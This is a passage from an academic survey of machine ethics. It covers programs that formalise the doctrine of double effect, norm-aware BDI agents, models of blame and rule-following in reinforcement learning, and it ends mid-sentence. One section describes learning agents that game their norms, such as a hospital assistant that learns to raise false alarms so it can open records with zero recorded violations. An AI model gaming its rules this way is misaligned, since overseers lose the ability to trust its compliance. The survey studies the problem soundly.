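The usual example comes from war. A tactical bomber destroys a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die. A terror bomber kills the same number of civilians in order to break the enemy's will. According to the doctrine, only the tactical bomber may go ahead, and only if the target is important enough to justify the deaths.

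A programmer can treat the list as four tests: a rule test on the act, an intention test on the harm, a causal test on the means and a comparison of results. An act has to pass all four, so the doctrine is stricter than any one of them alone. The nurse in case B still fails the rule test unless the hospital has written an exception for emergencies. The nurse in case C passes the rule test but fails the intention test if the program knows that she means to sell the patient's secrets.

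### The doctrine as a set of formulas

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote the conditions in a logic that has operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. Their program starts from background facts, a description of the situation and a number for how good or bad each effect is. It approves an act if, up to some chosen time limit:

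1. the act is not forbidden;
2. its net benefit is greater than a threshold, γ;
3. the agent intends at least one good effect, and the act would still pass the threshold without the good effects she doesn't intend;
4. she intends no bad effect;
5. no bad effect is a means to a good one.

They also state that the act must be unavoidable, meaning that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all. They left this condition out of the program because it needs difficult counterfactual reasoning.

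The program handles missing information differently depending on the condition. It counts an act as not forbidden unless it can prove a prohibition and, much as people do, treats the agent as having no bad intentions unless it can prove one. But it has to prove the net benefit, the good intention and the absence of a bad means.

To check whether a harm is a means to a good effect, the program lists the people and objects in the description of the harm. It deletes every statement about them from its model of the situation and works out whether the good effect would still follow. If it would not, the harm was a means to it.

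Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that this test becomes unintuitive when two events share an object. Suppose someone hits a window with a bat and the window breaks. Deleting the bat and the window prevents the breakage, but partly because no window is left to break. Similarly, if a drug makes a patient feel sick before it cures her, deleting every statement about the patient also deletes her cure. The test would count her nausea as a means of curing her, though it is plainly a side effect. I consider this a serious defect for a hospital program, since most medicines help and harm the same person.

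### Switching and pushing

In the pushing case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man onto the track in front of it, which will kill him. Many people who would allow the bystander to throw the switch would not allow her to push the man, although one person dies either way.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated both cases with two people on the main track instead of five. They gave each death a value of −1 and everything else a value of 0, and set the threshold at 0.5.

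| Condition | Throwing the switch | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| Act not forbidden | Pass: the program can't prove a prohibition | Pass: the program can't prove a prohibition |
| Net benefit above 0.5 | Pass: two deaths avoided, one caused, 2 − 1 = 1 | Pass: 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Good effect intended | Pass: she intends to save the two | Pass: she intends to save the two |
| No bad effect intended | Pass: the program can't prove that she intends the death | Pass: the program can't prove that she intends the death |
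| Harm not a means | Pass: without the man, the trolley still turns off and the two live | Fail: without the man, nothing stops the trolley and the two die |

The third condition would matter if the agent cared about only one of the two people. The program would not count the other rescue, so the net benefit would be 1 − 1 = 0, and the agent could not throw the switch.

Only the causal test separates these two cases, although the doctrine is known for its emphasis on intention. The intention tests contribute little because the program derives the agent's intention from a duty to save the two people, which is among its background facts. If the agent knows what situation she is in and believes that she has this duty, the program infers that she intends to fulfil it. It would attribute the same good intention to a murderer who knew his duty. The simulations show that the means test can distinguish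 switching from pushing, but not that the program can recognise a bad aim.

### Testing a model of causes

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) uses a simpler representation. HERA, a software library for robots, represents each act and consequence as either true or false and uses equations to specify which ones cause others. The modeller states how good or bad each one is and lists what the agent intends by each act. A model checker, a program that tests whether a formula is true in a given model, then evaluates each condition of the doctrine. This check always finishes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's logic can express more, but no procedure can settle every question in it.

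HERA tests whether a harm is a means to a good effect by checking whether the good effect would still have happened without the harm. In one example, a care robot tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. This is a lie, but he believes it, exercises and becomes healthier. His false belief is worth −1 and his health +5. He would not have exercised without the false belief, so the belief is a bad means and the doctrine forbids the lie. If the modeller instead gave the −1 to the act of lying, the lie would fail the rule test. IMMANUEL, a robot that runs HERA, can tell people which condition an act failed.

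The test gives a stranger result for an overloaded boat. The boat will sink and drown all four people on board unless the crew throw the biggest one into the sea. HERA permits this because he would have drowned anyway, so by its definition of cause, throwing him overboard doesn't cause his death. That reason is wrong, though some people will agree with the verdict, because he drowns as a result of the crew throwing him in. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, acknowledge this kind of failure with the example of a man who is shot when he is already about to die of poison.

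HERA can also handle uncertainty about what is good, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord leave for later work. In a deliberately silly example, a robot that doesn't know whether people value cakes or deaths can either bake a cake or kill three people. At first it gives each act a 50% chance of being permissible under the doctrine. After it sees someone praise a cake, it raises the chance for baking to 80%, and after it sees someone condemn a death, it lowers the chance for killing to 20%. These results follow correctly from the probabilities Lindner and colleagues chose, but nobody would want a robot to act on them.

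### The house that would not evacuate

The most informative test of these formalisations was accidental. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home controlled by Juno, a new implementation of HERA that also lets programmers verify how an agent will behave. If there is a fire at night, the house should turn on the lights so that people can see their way out, which is worth +10 because it makes them safe. The designers had given the lights a value of −1 because they use electricity.

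The house did not evacuate its residents. The doctrine ruled out using the lights because they had a negative value and were a means to the residents' safety, even though the total value was 10 − 1 = 9. Dennis and Fisher argue that many people could have read and approved every line of this model without noticing the problem. That is a good reason to check a program's verdicts as well as its principles.

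Juno's designers could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on. People's escape would still depend on the lights but not on the cost of the electricity, which would become a side effect.

Another solution is to apply the ban on harmful means only to grave harms such as killing, as the traditional doctrine does. This would save the residents, but it might still stop a surgeon from amputating a leg to save the patient's life. Lindner and Bentzen's program for Kantian ethics handles amputation better because it requires that anyone affected by the means also benefit from the goal. The surgeon may operate because the amputation saves the patient, but nobody may push the man in front of the trolley, since he gains nothing from the rescue. The rule would also let the house turn on its lights, because the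 people who pay for the electricity are the ones who escape.

### Checking a whole plan

A robot usually has to choose a series of actions. If it judged each one separately, it might reject a step that does some harm now but makes a much greater benefit possible later. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) therefore applies the doctrine to whole plans. A plan is permissible only if no action in it is bad in itself, its goal includes something good and nothing bad, no harm is a means to the goal, and the final state has a positive total value.

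Their checker permits the switch but rejects the push, both because the man's death is a means and because the modeller has given the act of pushing a value of −1. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord gave pushing no such value, so it failed only one of their conditions.

The means test is harder for plans, because the same effect can occur more than once. Suppose a robot turns on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object. The object is still visible if we delete the light from only one action, so we have to delete it from both to show that the light was a means. Deleting every occurrence doesn't always work either. If a robot presses a toggle switch twice, deleting one press changes the lamp's final state, but deleting both doesn't. The checker therefore has to consider every combination of occurrences, and 20 occurrences have more than a million combinations.

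Checking a plan against the doctrine is co-NP-complete. A single combination is enough to prove that a plan breaks the means condition, but every known method sometimes needs a very long search to find one. Checking that no action is bad in itself takes only one pass through the plan. Checking that a plan is the best available, as utilitarianism requires, is PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe is harder still, because the program has to compare the plan's result with every reachable state.

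A fuller version of the doctrine may not have this advantage over utilitarianism. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* adds that an agent who could achieve the good effect without the bad one should do so. None of these formalisations includes that requirement. A program that included it would have to search for less harmful plans, and that search would probably be about as hard as the utilitarian one.

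### Logic programs

Few people have built such systems. In *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) reviewed 60 papers and listed three that put the doctrine into practice. The three are the work of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, the plan checker, and *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, by Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia.

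That framework belongs to a separate line of work in logic programming, the family of methods that includes answer set programming. Pereira and Saptawijaya use counterfactuals to check whether a harm is a means, as HERA does. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, avoid counterfactuals and follow the chain of events that actually occurs. For the pushing case, their program records that someone pushes a group of people onto the track, that the train hits them, and that this crash kills them and prevents another crash further along. The program concludes that the push is impermissible.

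A method of this kind should do better with the boat, because it can trace the man's death to the event that killed him. The group's later paper, *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (2018), adds counterfactuals. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) continues the work with another definition of causation in answer set programming.

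Govindarajulu and Bringsjord object that ordinary logic programs can't represent states of mind safely. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, and Moe owns the knife. In a logic that lets us replace one name for a thing with another, it follows that she knows Moe is the killer, even if she doesn't know whose knife it is. Intention causes the same problem. The objection matters for a program that reasons about what several agents know and intend, but much less for one that only looks up a list of goals.

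### Where does the intention come from?

None of the systems below works out an agent's aims by observing her behaviour.

| System | Source of the intention | Test for a harmful means |
|---|---|---|
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | Derived from a duty the agent believes she has; otherwise the system being checked must supply it | Delete every statement about the things involved in the harm |
| HERA | The modeller lists it for each act | Suppose that the harm had not happened |
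| Juno, for double effect | The modeller lists it for each act | Suppose that the harm had not happened |
| Plan checker | The goal given to the planner | Delete the harm from any combination of actions |

Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues report in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* that users found it hard to list the goals of every act correctly. For Kantian reasoning, their version of Juno requires only a list of the whole system's goals. Juno then treats a result as an act's goal if the act causes the result and the result is on that list. This saves work, but Juno can't detect a goal that nobody listed.

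Govindarajulu and Bringsjord explain why a program needs the intention as a separate input. Two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog, and each hits the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and does so whenever it can. The doctrine permits the other car's act but not this one's, although both cars did the same thing. We can't apply the doctrine to a car if we can observe only its movements, and if we ask the car what it intended, we have to trust its answer.

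A human modeller who tells the program what an agent intends can also let a moral judgement affect that description, as people did when they judged Knobe's chairman. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone diverts the trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower. We may be tempted to say that this person intended the workman's death, but that the bystander who diverts the trolley to save five people only foresaw it.

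### "I only needed his body"

Someone who pushes the man could say that she needed his body on the track but not his death, and that she would be delighted if he survived. Described this way, his death is a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Some harms seem too close to an agent's means to count as side effects, but it is hard to say how close a harm must be. Many philosophers have proposed answers, but according to the encyclopedia, no clear solution has emerged.

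A modeller can create the same problem by choosing different variables. In the plan checker's model of the pushing case, the man is either on the bridge or dead on the track, so deleting his death puts him back on the bridge and the trolley kills the five. If we record his position and his death separately, the program can delete his death and leave his body in the way. The five then survive without his death, so pushing him passes the means test. Pushing him would then fail the doctrine only because the modeller had called pushing bad in itself.

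Dennis and Fisher's solution for the smart home uses the same move, since it separates the lights from their cost. The move seems sensible in the smart home and outrageous on the bridge, but the formal test does not distinguish the two cases.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's deletion test resists this move because it removes every statement about the man, including where his body is. It therefore checks whether the plan needed him, not whether it needed him dead. The philosopher Warren Quinn answered the closeness problem in a similar way. He thought the doctrine should count most heavily against agents who deliberately involve people in something to serve a purpose, when that involvement harms them, whether or not the agent strictly intended the harm.

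However, Quinn's version also covers some acts that most of us admire, such as a soldier throwing himself on a grenade to shield his friends. Shelly Kagan points out that if someone else had shoved the soldier onto it, we would say that person intended the harm as a means, so we should say the same of the soldier who jumps. Quinn can reply that his principle only requires a stronger justification for such acts and doesn't ban them. The soldier's consent seems to me a better explanation of why the act is permissible, but none of these programs includes a condition about consent.

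### The loop and triple effect

On the loop track, the trolley would come back and kill the five if it did not hit the man. He is therefore a means under the deletion test, which forbids throwing the switch, although Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say most philosophers would permit it.

The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to deal with such cases. She distinguishes acting in order to cause a harm from acting because the harm will occur. The bystander turns the trolley to get it away from the five. The bystander would not turn it if the man were not there to stop it from coming back, but on Kamm's view need not be aiming to hit him.

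In the simulations by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, pushing the man failed only the ban on harmful means. If their program dropped that ban and kept the one on intended harm, which is the obvious way to program triple effect, it would permit pushing as well. They describe their formalisation as including triple effect, but neither of the two cases they ran includes the loop.

To permit the loop and forbid the push, a program would need an intention test that distinguishes them. The counterfactual test described earlier doesn't, because it implies that the bystander in the loop case intends to hit the man. Until someone can write Kamm's distinction as a procedure, a designer has to forbid both acts, permit both, or add a separate rule against pushing people.

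### How much good is enough?

Mangan's "proportionately grave reason" has to become a number before a program can use it, and the doctrine doesn't specify which number is right. With a threshold of 0.5, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program allows the bystander to kill one person to save two. With a threshold of 1 it would not, because the net benefit is exactly 1 and has to exceed the threshold.

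Designers also have to decide which results to count. HERA adds up only what the act causes. The plan checker adds up everything in the final state, so a plan that saves five people and kills one would fail the check if the model also included ten people who were already dead, since 5 − 1 − 10 = −6.

Critics of the doctrine say its demand for proportion is too vague, and that explaining what justifies a particular harm makes the doctrine unnecessary. A defender could reply that people can at least inspect a number in a program, and that different users can choose different numbers. I think the critics are right that the number leaves out part of the justification, because someone who knows the threshold is 0.5 still doesn't know whether the bomber should have warned the civilians first, as the laws of war normally require.

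Following Quinn's view, a program could use two thresholds, with a higher one for harm that comes from using people. It could then permit pushing one man to save a million people, which an absolute ban on harmful means would forbid. But the designer would have to justify both thresholds.

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) states the doctrine in ordinary language, without numbers, in a constitution (a written set of principles) for a "deontological agent". Under one article, harm is impermissible if the agent intends it as a means or an end, and "potentially permissible" if she only foresees it. Under another, good results never justify breaking a moral constraint. An agent that follows this constitution has to decide for itself whether the man's death is a means, and how much good would make a foreseen death acceptable.

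## How else can intentions and rules be combined in one system?

The doctrine of double effect requires an act to pass all of its tests. A designer can also combine intentions and rules by ranking an agent's obligations against its desires, running the intention test only when someone breaks a rule, adding the results of the intention and rule tests, or training an agent to do a task while following rules. These designs differ in how they treat the nurses in cases B and C and in how people can game them.

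### Ranking obligations against desires

Many artificial agents are BDI agents, programs that keep explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) added obligations as a fourth component. The intentions in BOID are prior intentions, meaning actions the agent committed to in earlier decisions. They keep its behaviour stable when new desires come up. BOID outputs a set of goals for the agent to aim at next. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) explain in *BOID\** that an ordinary planner can then pursue these goals.

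Each component is a set of defeasible rules, and the agent resolves conflicts by the order in which it applies them. Once a rule has added a conclusion, no later rule can contradict it. Of the 24 possible orders of the four components, Broersen and colleagues keep the six that start with beliefs, because an agent whose desires came first would be prone to wishful thinking. Such an agent could plan a long holiday while believing that it can't get time off work. Of these six orders, a "social" agent uses one that puts obligations before desires, and a "selfish" agent uses one that puts desires before obligations.

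Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, give the example of an agent that intends to go to a conference in Washington. It has an obligation to take a cheap room and a desire to stay close to the conference, but it believes that no cheap rooms are close. A social agent reasons as follows:

1. It applies its prior intention and concludes that it will go to Washington.
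2. It applies its obligation and concludes that it will take a cheap room.
3. It returns to its beliefs and infers that the room won't be close to the conference.
4. Its desire for a close room now contradicts what it has concluded, so it ignores the desire.

A selfish agent applies the desire at step 2, infers that the room won't be cheap, and ignores the obligation. The two agents have the same beliefs, desires, obligations and intentions.

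The return to beliefs at step 3 lets the agent work out the consequences of a choice before committing to it. Broersen and colleagues borrow an example in which Al has promised one task to Bob and another to Chris, and can't do both. If Al decides not to do Bob's task, he must tell Bob. The task may be trivial, but failing to tell Bob would make Al look unreliable, so Al should consider that duty before he chooses. BOID therefore works out complete sets of conclusions before selecting one. Broersen and colleagues list several ways to select a set, including at random, but say all of them have drawbacks.

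A social agent can still break rules if it ranks its prior intentions above its obligations. For example, if such an agent has decided to go to the cinema and then acquires a duty to visit its mother, it goes to the cinema unless something makes it reconsider. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, describe BOID's socially responsible agents as always choosing actions that fulfil their obligations, but this is true only of agents that also rank obligations above prior intentions.

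Suppose a hospital assistant built this way has to decide whether to open a record. In case B, the emergency, a social assistant leaves the record closed, however much it wants to help the patient. In case C, it opens the authorised record to look for gossip, if it has that desire, because no obligation forbids it. Ranking obligations first matters only when an obligation and a desire conflict, so it doesn't stop the assistant from acting on bad desires that the rules permit. A selfish assistant gets case B right but will also open an unauthorised record for gossip.

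Dastani and van der Torre suggest dividing the components to be more precise. The hospital could rank the desire to save a life above the access rule, and the access rule above every other desire. That deals with B and D. To deal with C, the hospital would still need a rule against seeking gossip.

Other BDI designs differ mainly in whether the agent can break a rule. Yan and colleagues call enforcement "regimented" if it prevents violations and "regulated" if it allows them but attaches consequences. NoA, an architecture with regimented norms, filters out every action that would violate a norm the agent has adopted. A later extension only labels those actions and lets the agent decide whether to take them. *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, by Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, presents ν-BDI, an architecture that labels each step of a plan with the norms that apply to it,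 ranks the plans, and chooses the one that violates the norms least. If every way of treating a patient breaks some rule, a strict filter leaves the agent with no plan, but ν-BDI can still choose one.

### Checking the rule first

A program that judges other people could run the rule test on everyone and look into intention only when it finds a violation. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, propose that people assign blame in roughly this way:

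1. They notice an event that violates a norm.
2. They ask whether an agent caused it. If nobody did, there is no one to blame.
3. They ask whether the agent brought it about intentionally.
4. If she did, they consider her reasons, and blame her less if the reasons justify the act. If she didn't, they consider whether she should have prevented the event and whether she could have.

The answer at step 3 determines what evidence matters next. The nurse in case B opened the record deliberately, so her reason matters, and the emergency is a good one. The nurse who mistyped a number had no reason for the mistake, so what matters is whether she should and could have checked the number.

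Malle and colleagues tested the order by telling people about norm violations and letting them ask for more information. People who knew only that something bad had happened mostly asked what caused it. Those who knew an agent had caused it mostly asked whether it was intentional, and those who knew it was intentional mostly asked for the agent's reasons. When the event was unintentional, people often asked whether the agent could have prevented it, but also about background details and other people's involvement. In a second version, the experimenters offered different kinds of information, and people most readily accepted the kind the theory predicted, even with only two seconds to decide.

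Another experiment tested whether the two branches at step 4 are separate. Participants read, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people assume was an accident, and said how much they blamed him. They were slower to revise their judgement if they then learned Eric's reasons, which meant switching branches, than if they learned whether he could have prevented it. The delay remained when most of the stories required a switch, so surprise doesn't seem to explain it.

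These experiments give good evidence about the order in which people look for information, but weaker evidence about whether their earlier answers stay fixed. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, replies that blame may be a process that runs in both directions and repeats. Guglielmo (2015) reviews a family of models in which people's perceptions of cause and intention are biased, and Knobe's chairman experiment fits these models. A programmer can make each step final, but the program's judgments will then sometimes differ from people's.

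The human version of step 1 is also broader than a check of an access log. Malle and colleagues count a plan to hurt someone as a norm violation, even if the person hasn't carried it out. Someone who heard that the nurse in case C hoped to sell a patient's secrets would start to blame her immediately. A program that runs only when someone breaks the access rule would never examine her.

An invented example can illustrate what the gate saves and what it misses. Staff open 1,000 records and mean harm in 20 cases. They break the access rule 100 times, and mean harm in 15 of those cases. An intention test is right 90% of the time, whether or not the person means harm.

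| | Test every access | Test only rule-breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Intention tests run | 1,000 | 100 |
| Ill-meant accesses caught | 18 | 13.5 |
| Innocent accesses flagged | 98 | 8.5 |
| Ill-meant accesses missed | 2 | 6.5 |

Testing everyone catches more of the ill-meant accesses, but only 16% of the alarms are correct, because even a fairly accurate test makes many mistakes when applied to 980 innocent accesses. With the gate, 61% of the alarms are correct, but the program misses all five of the ill-meant accesses that broke no rule and another 1.5 that it tests and wrongly clears.

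The gate also depends on wrongdoers continuing to break the rule. Suppose ten of the 15 ill-meant rule-breakers learn to get authorised first. The gate then catches only 4.5 of the 20 ill-meant accesses. The hospital could also test a random sample of authorised accesses, but few of them are ill-meant. With the original numbers, testing a random tenth of the 900 authorised accesses would flag about nine innocent ones and catch, on average, fewer than one of the five ill-meant ones. Sampling would probably be useful mainly as a deterrent.

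### Adding the results together

A weighted sum lets a good aim make up for a broken rule, or the reverse. Let *i* be the probability that the agent had a harmful aim, and let *r* be 1 if she broke a rule in force and 0 if she didn't. The designer chooses a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for intention, and the program computes

score = w(1 − i) + (1 − w)(1 − r),

where a higher score is better. With invented values of *i*, the four nurses score as follows:

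| Case | i | r | Score if w = 0.8 | Score if w = 0.4 | Score if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: authorised, to treat | 0.05 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.975 |
| B: unauthorised, emergency | 0.05 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.475 |
| C: authorised, for gossip | 0.9 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| D: unauthorised, for gossip | 0.9 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

If the pass mark is 0.5 and the weight is 0.8, the nurse who broke a rule in an emergency passes and the one who wanted gossip fails. A weight of 0.4 reverses both results. The evidence about the nurses is the same in both columns, so the designer's choice of weight settles the dispute between B and C.

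The pass mark matters as much as the weight. With a weight of 0.5 and a pass mark of 0.8, only A passes, so the sum in effect requires passing both tests. Lowering the pass mark to 0.4 lets everyone but D pass, so passing either test is enough.

The trolley model of 2015 can't provide an experimental value for the weight, because it weighs intention against lives, not against rules. The theory of Malle and colleagues also suggests that no single weight will reproduce human blame. In the sum, breaking a rule always counts for 1 − w, whatever the agent's reasons, but people blame someone very little for an intentional violation with a good justification, and they ask different questions about an accident. The formula also treats every rule alike, so opening the wrong record counts as much as giving a fatal dose, unless the designer replaces *r* with a measure of how serious the breach was.

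Agents can also use a sum to choose their own plans. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital adds 25 to a plan's total, and organising a survivors' camp adds 18. Building a shelter too soon after a shock violates a norm and subtracts 5, and failing to stop water distribution after someone detects poison subtracts 10. The agent considers plans that break norms as well as plans that obey them, and picks one with the highest total.

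On those numbers, a plan that achieved both goals but built the shelter too early would be worth 25 + 18 − 5 = 38. Running only the hospital and obeying both norms would be worth 25, so the agent would break the shelter norm. If the penalty for breaking it were 20 instead of 5, the first plan would be worth 23 and the agent would obey both norms. Shams and colleagues prove that their program finds the solutions their model defines. This proof is useful, but it doesn't establish that 5 is the right penalty for putting survivors in a building that might collapse.

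In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues object that people don't usually compare options by adding up a single utility. In their example, a commuter must have a ticket to ride a train or else pay a fine. Their method turns this norm into a goal with three possible plans: ride without a ticket, buy one, or do nothing because the norm doesn't apply. The designer labels riding without a ticket with the expected fine and a loss of reputation, and buying one with the price and a contribution to the public good. The agent then chooses by its preferences between these labels, without converting them into one number. A designer still has to supply the preferences, but anyone can read them to find out why the agent bought a ticket.

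### Training an agent to follow rules

Designers can't always list an agent's plans in advance. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it corrects the estimate:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

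R is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is its current situation, and the maximum is the value of the best action a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how much each update changes the estimate, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The formula has no term for rules, so the designer has to decide where to add them.

Alcaraz builds the π-NoCCHIO ("Pinocchio") pipeline from earlier systems that take different approaches to this question. AJAR has a set of judges, each scoring the agent's conduct on one moral value. It combines their scores with the task reward, much as the weighted sum above does. The NGRL (norm-guided reinforcement learning) agent puts compliance with norms first, then uses the task reward to choose among the acceptable actions.

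Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a self-driving taxi earns 10 if it speeds and 7 if it keeps to the limit. If AJAR's judges subtract 2 for speeding, speeding still earns 8, so the taxi learns to speed. If they subtract 4, speeding earns only 6, so the taxi learns to keep to the limit. An agent that ranks compliance first keeps to the limit even if speeding would earn it 1,000. Alcaraz thinks AJAR's approach suits ethical questions that call for compromise, but not norms that people treat as obligations. However, a strict ranking can make an agent give up a large reward to avoid a tiny risk of a violation. NGRL therefore uses thresholds, but Alcaraz considers their choice arbitrary.

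The adviser in π-NoCCHIO, which is based on the Jiminy architecture, first weighs the arguments of stakeholders such as the user, the police and the manufacturer. For example, the argument that a passenger is having a heart attack may create an exception to the ban on speeding, and the argument that the road is icy may defeat that exception. The pipeline then turns the result into a signal that the agent can learn from. Another program, ARIA, learns the exceptions from data about behaviour, but someone has to give it the norm first. Alcaraz tested the learning agent in simulated taxi worlds and the other parts of the pipeline separately, so it is unclear how well the whole pipeline would work on a real road.

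None of these systems tests the agent's intention. The designer gives the agent a task and assumes the task is good. But the agent can learn to game its norms, a problem Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. One way is to create the conditions for an exception. For example, if a hospital assistant may open any record during an emergency and can also raise the alarm, it may learn to raise the alarm whenever it needs a record. Its count of violations will stay at zero.

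Alcaraz studied this problem in small test environments that varied whether the agent or something else caused the exception, whether the agent could have reached its goal without it, and whether the agent had another goal that required passing through the same situation. The last variation is close to a test of means and side effects. Suppose one assistant raises the alarm because a patient has collapsed and then opens the record, while another raises the alarm in order to open the record. Both do the same things in the same order, but only the second is practising avoidance, and we have to know why each raised the alarm to tell them apart. Punishing every agent that triggers an exception would teach the first assistant not to report emergencies.

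### What each test costs, and how people get round it

An intention test needs far more information than a rule test, but the law sometimes uses a test that falls between the two. In most negligence cases, as Kupfer and colleagues describe, a court asks what a reasonable person would have done and doesn't have to establish what the defendant foresaw. English courts, for example, can hold a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one. A hospital could similarly use a log to check whether a nurse confirmed the patient's name before she opened the record. This would help with the nurse who mistyped a number, but not in case C, because a nurse who wants to sell a celebrity's secrets will also make sure she has the right patient.

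Rules are also more predictable. A nurse can usually find out before she acts whether a rule forbids something, but she can't know how a program will estimate her aim. People also estimate each other's aims inconsistently. In one American experiment that Kupfer and colleagues review, strong partisans reduced their blame less for the same excuse when the wrongdoer belonged to the other side. In another, people attributed more intention to political or racial outsiders although they had the same information about everyone. A program that learned to recognise bad aims from such answers would probably learn the bias too. Rules avoid this problem at the moment of judgement, but a biased manager can still write a biased rule.

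The designs differ in how much computing power they need and when they need it. A gate reduces computation by running the more demanding test less often. BOID needs little computation if every rule has its own priority, because the agent then builds only one set of conclusions. If several rules are tied, it has to build a separate set for each way of breaking the tie. The Jiminy architecture needs a lot of computation because it has to construct and evaluate a network of arguments. A learning agent does most of its computation during training and can then act quickly, which is an advantage in a taxi.

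Blame is harder to justify than a verdict that someone broke a rule. Malle and colleagues point out that people accept "It's just wrong, I can't tell you why" but not "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why". Someone who blames another person must be able to cite evidence, such as what that person knew or could have prevented. According to *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, communities set standards for that evidence because unjustified blame is harmful. A gate produces the evidence in a natural order: the nurse opened the record, she had no authorisation, she did it deliberately, and there was no emergency.

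A weighted sum is much harder to explain. With a weight of 0.8, the nurse in case B scores 0.76. A nurse who broke no rule but has a 30% chance of having been looking for gossip gets the same score, since 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.76. The hospital ought to ask the first nurse about the emergency and look for more evidence about the second, but the score doesn't show which response is needed. A program can avoid this by reporting both results alongside the total. A learned agent may have nothing comparable to report. π-NoCCHIO's arguments can explain why a norm applied to the taxi, but not why the taxi drove as it did.

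People game rule tests with loopholes and intention tests with excuses, and a weighted sum leaves room for both. For example, the nurse in case D wants gossip and has no authorisation. If the weight on intention is 0.4 and the pass mark is 0.5, even a perfect excuse would raise her score only to 0.4. But if she gets herself authorised, her case becomes case C and she passes with 0.64. If the weight is 0.8, authorisation raises her score only to 0.28, but she can pass without it if her excuse lowers the estimated probability of a harmful aim from 0.9 to 0.375.

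Requiring her to pass both tests closes both routes, since she would need the authorisation and the story. But the honest nurse in case B would also fail unless the hospital made an exception for emergencies, and someone could then fake an emergency. English law has dealt with a related problem, in which a defendant causes his own lack of a guilty mind. In *R v Lipman* (1970), a man who had taken LSD killed his partner while he believed he was fighting snakes. The court could convict him because he had brought about his own lack of intention. A hospital could likewise refuse the exception to anyone who raised a false alarm, provided that someone checks afterwards whether a patient was in danger.

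## When should an agent set a rule aside?

A hospital can foresee emergencies and write an exception for them, and a defeasible rule will then give way. But nobody can list every exception in advance, so a nurse or a program will sometimes have to decide whether to break a rule in a situation its authors never considered. People often make such decisions, usually about small things. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied how people make them, using the familiar rule against cutting in line.

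### Who may skip the line?

Awad and colleagues recruited 407 people online and analysed the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about a line at a deli (12 scenarios), outside a bathroom (7) or at airport security (6). In each scenario someone had a different reason for cutting in line, and participants said whether cutting was acceptable. They also rated, from −50 to +50, how it would affect the person cutting, the people at the front, middle and back, and the line as a whole. They then rated how people would fare if everyone in that situation cut in line, and how likely the situation was to arise on a given day.

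If people had simply applied a rule against cutting in line, they would have rejected almost every request. Awad and colleagues also considered a narrower rule, that you have to wait only if you want the line's main service. At the deli, they counted buying something as the main service. Under this rule, a customer who wants another soda must wait, while one who has dropped his soup spoon can go straight to the cashier for a new one, even if both requests take equally long.

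This narrower rule already contains an intention test. Both customers walk past the line and ask the cashier for something, but only one means to buy. A hospital rule that staff may open records only for treatment also contains an intention test.

Even the narrower rule did not explain the answers. Under it, a diabetic who urgently needs sugar would have to go to the back of the line because he wants to buy something, but a customer could cut in to ask a series of questions about next week's catering order. The rule also gives only a yes or no for each scenario, whereas the share of people who approved varied by degrees.

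The more people thought cutting in line would leave others worse off, the less they approved of it. Their verdicts correlated most strongly with how they rated everyone in that situation cutting. The benefit to the person cutting had no clear influence, which is surprising because some of the cutters were ill. Approval at the airport differed from approval at the deli and the bathroom, but the reasons for cutting differed too, so the setting may not explain the difference.

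These correlations don't prove that the ratings produced the verdicts. Someone who has already decided that cutting is fine may conclude that it would do little harm if everyone did it. Half the participants gave their ratings before their verdicts and half afterwards, and the order made no significant difference. So thinking about the consequences did not change people's minds, perhaps because they had already thought about them.

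To put these judgements into a program, Awad and colleagues extended the CP-net, a network that stores conditional preferences such as "I prefer red wine to white if meat is served". Their version, the SEP-net, has three kinds of variable:

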